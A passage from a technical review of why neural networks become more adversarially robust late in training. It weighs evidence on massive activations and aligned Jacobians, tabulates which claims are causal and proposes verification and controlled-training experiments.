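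This result is weaker evidence about robustness, because clean accuracy also fell, by 37.5 points in the GPT. A badly damaged network may change its answers easily just because its margins are small everywhere. The random control doesn't rule this out, since it left clean accuracy almost intact. A matched control would damage the network in some other way until clean accuracy fell by the same amount, so that consistency could be compared.

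Local complexity also doesn't explain why the size of the effect varies. Complexity rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia, but consistency fell by 45% in ViT Tiny and 85% in Pythia. Pythia's consistency was close to zero both before and after the intervention. Its percentages fit a sample of 512 predictions, of which about 34 survived the attack before the intervention and 5 afterwards.

Massive activations may not be necessary for the late rise. In fully connected networks without residual connections, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the large values appear in the first layer and fade in later ones. The 2024 MNIST network was of this type, and its robustness still rose late. In some language models, such as LLaMA 2, massive activations do not appear on every token. The researchers suggest checking whether these models show delayed robustness, which would test the theory with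 little compute wherever checkpoints are available.

### Aligned Jacobians

Walker and colleagues call a network aligned at an image x when each row of its Jacobian, the gradient of one class's score, is a multiple of x. For ReLU networks with no bias effects, they prove that an aligned network achieves the lowest training loss under a cap on the Jacobian's size.

They also prove that alignment is the most robust choice when all rows are multiples of a single vector v. The scores near x then depend only on the weighted sum v·x, and the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest point where this sum changes sign is $v\cdot x / \|v\|_2$. For x = (3, 4), the distance is 25/5 = 5 when v = (3, 4), which is aligned with x, and 3 when v = (1, 0).

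This result doesn't carry over to an L-infinity radius, where the distance is $v\cdot x / \|v\|_1$. That distance is 25/7 ≈ 3.57 for the aligned choice and 4 for v = (0, 1), so alignment is no longer optimal for the kind of perturbation that most robustness curves use. The theorem also assumes the linear function around x holds everywhere, but in a real network some unit will usually switch on or off long before the perturbation reaches that distance.

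The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems because they change the Jacobian during training. In the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, the Jacobian penalty that improved robustness also raised alignment, which stayed low with weight decay alone. In an MNIST run with enlarged starting weights, reducing the Jacobian's size let test accuracy rise, and keeping it large prevented the rise. However, the MNIST experiment measured only clean accuracy.

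The penalty both aligns the gradients and shrinks them. At the same margin, smaller gradients increase the flip radius whatever their direction, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that alignment caused the increase in robustness. The 2024 networks became more robust without any such penalty, and their Jacobians may or may not have become aligned.

### Which claims are causal

| Claim | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
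| --- | --- | --- |
| Long ordinary training can raise robustness at small radii | Late rise under AutoAttack in several networks | Direct measurement, with a light attack |
| Region migration makes networks robust | Both occur late in the same runs, and a conditional bound links them | Correlational |
| Massive activations keep switching boundaries away from the data | Setting them to zero raises local complexity | Causal, in finished networks |
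| Massive activations make networks robust | Setting them to zero lowers consistency, but also clean accuracy | Causal, but confounded |
| A smaller, more aligned Jacobian makes networks robust | A penalty during training raises accuracy under AutoAttack | Causal for the penalty, untested for the spontaneous rise |

A verifier could settle whether the rise is real on MNIST by measuring true robust accuracy at a radius of 0.03 before and after the rise, without relying on an attack. The fully connected network of Humayun and colleagues has at most 800 ReLU units, far fewer than the 4,804 in the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, although those networks were trained in a way that made verification easy. If region migration is real, the later checkpoint should also be easier to verify, because fewer units would be able to switch between active and inactive within that radius.

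Finding the cause requires changing training itself. Someone could train a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation, save a checkpoint just before robust accuracy starts to rise, and continue training three copies from it. The first would train as before, the second would have a cap on its largest activations, and the third would have a penalty that keeps the gradient of the margin from shrinking relative to the margin. If the capped copy reached the same clean accuracy as the first and still became robust, massive activations would not be the cause. If local complexity fell in the third copy but robustness did not rise, region migration alone would not be enough to cause the rise. Each copy would need testing with the full AutoAttack at several radii, and each would need several training runs because differences between single runs could be due to chance.
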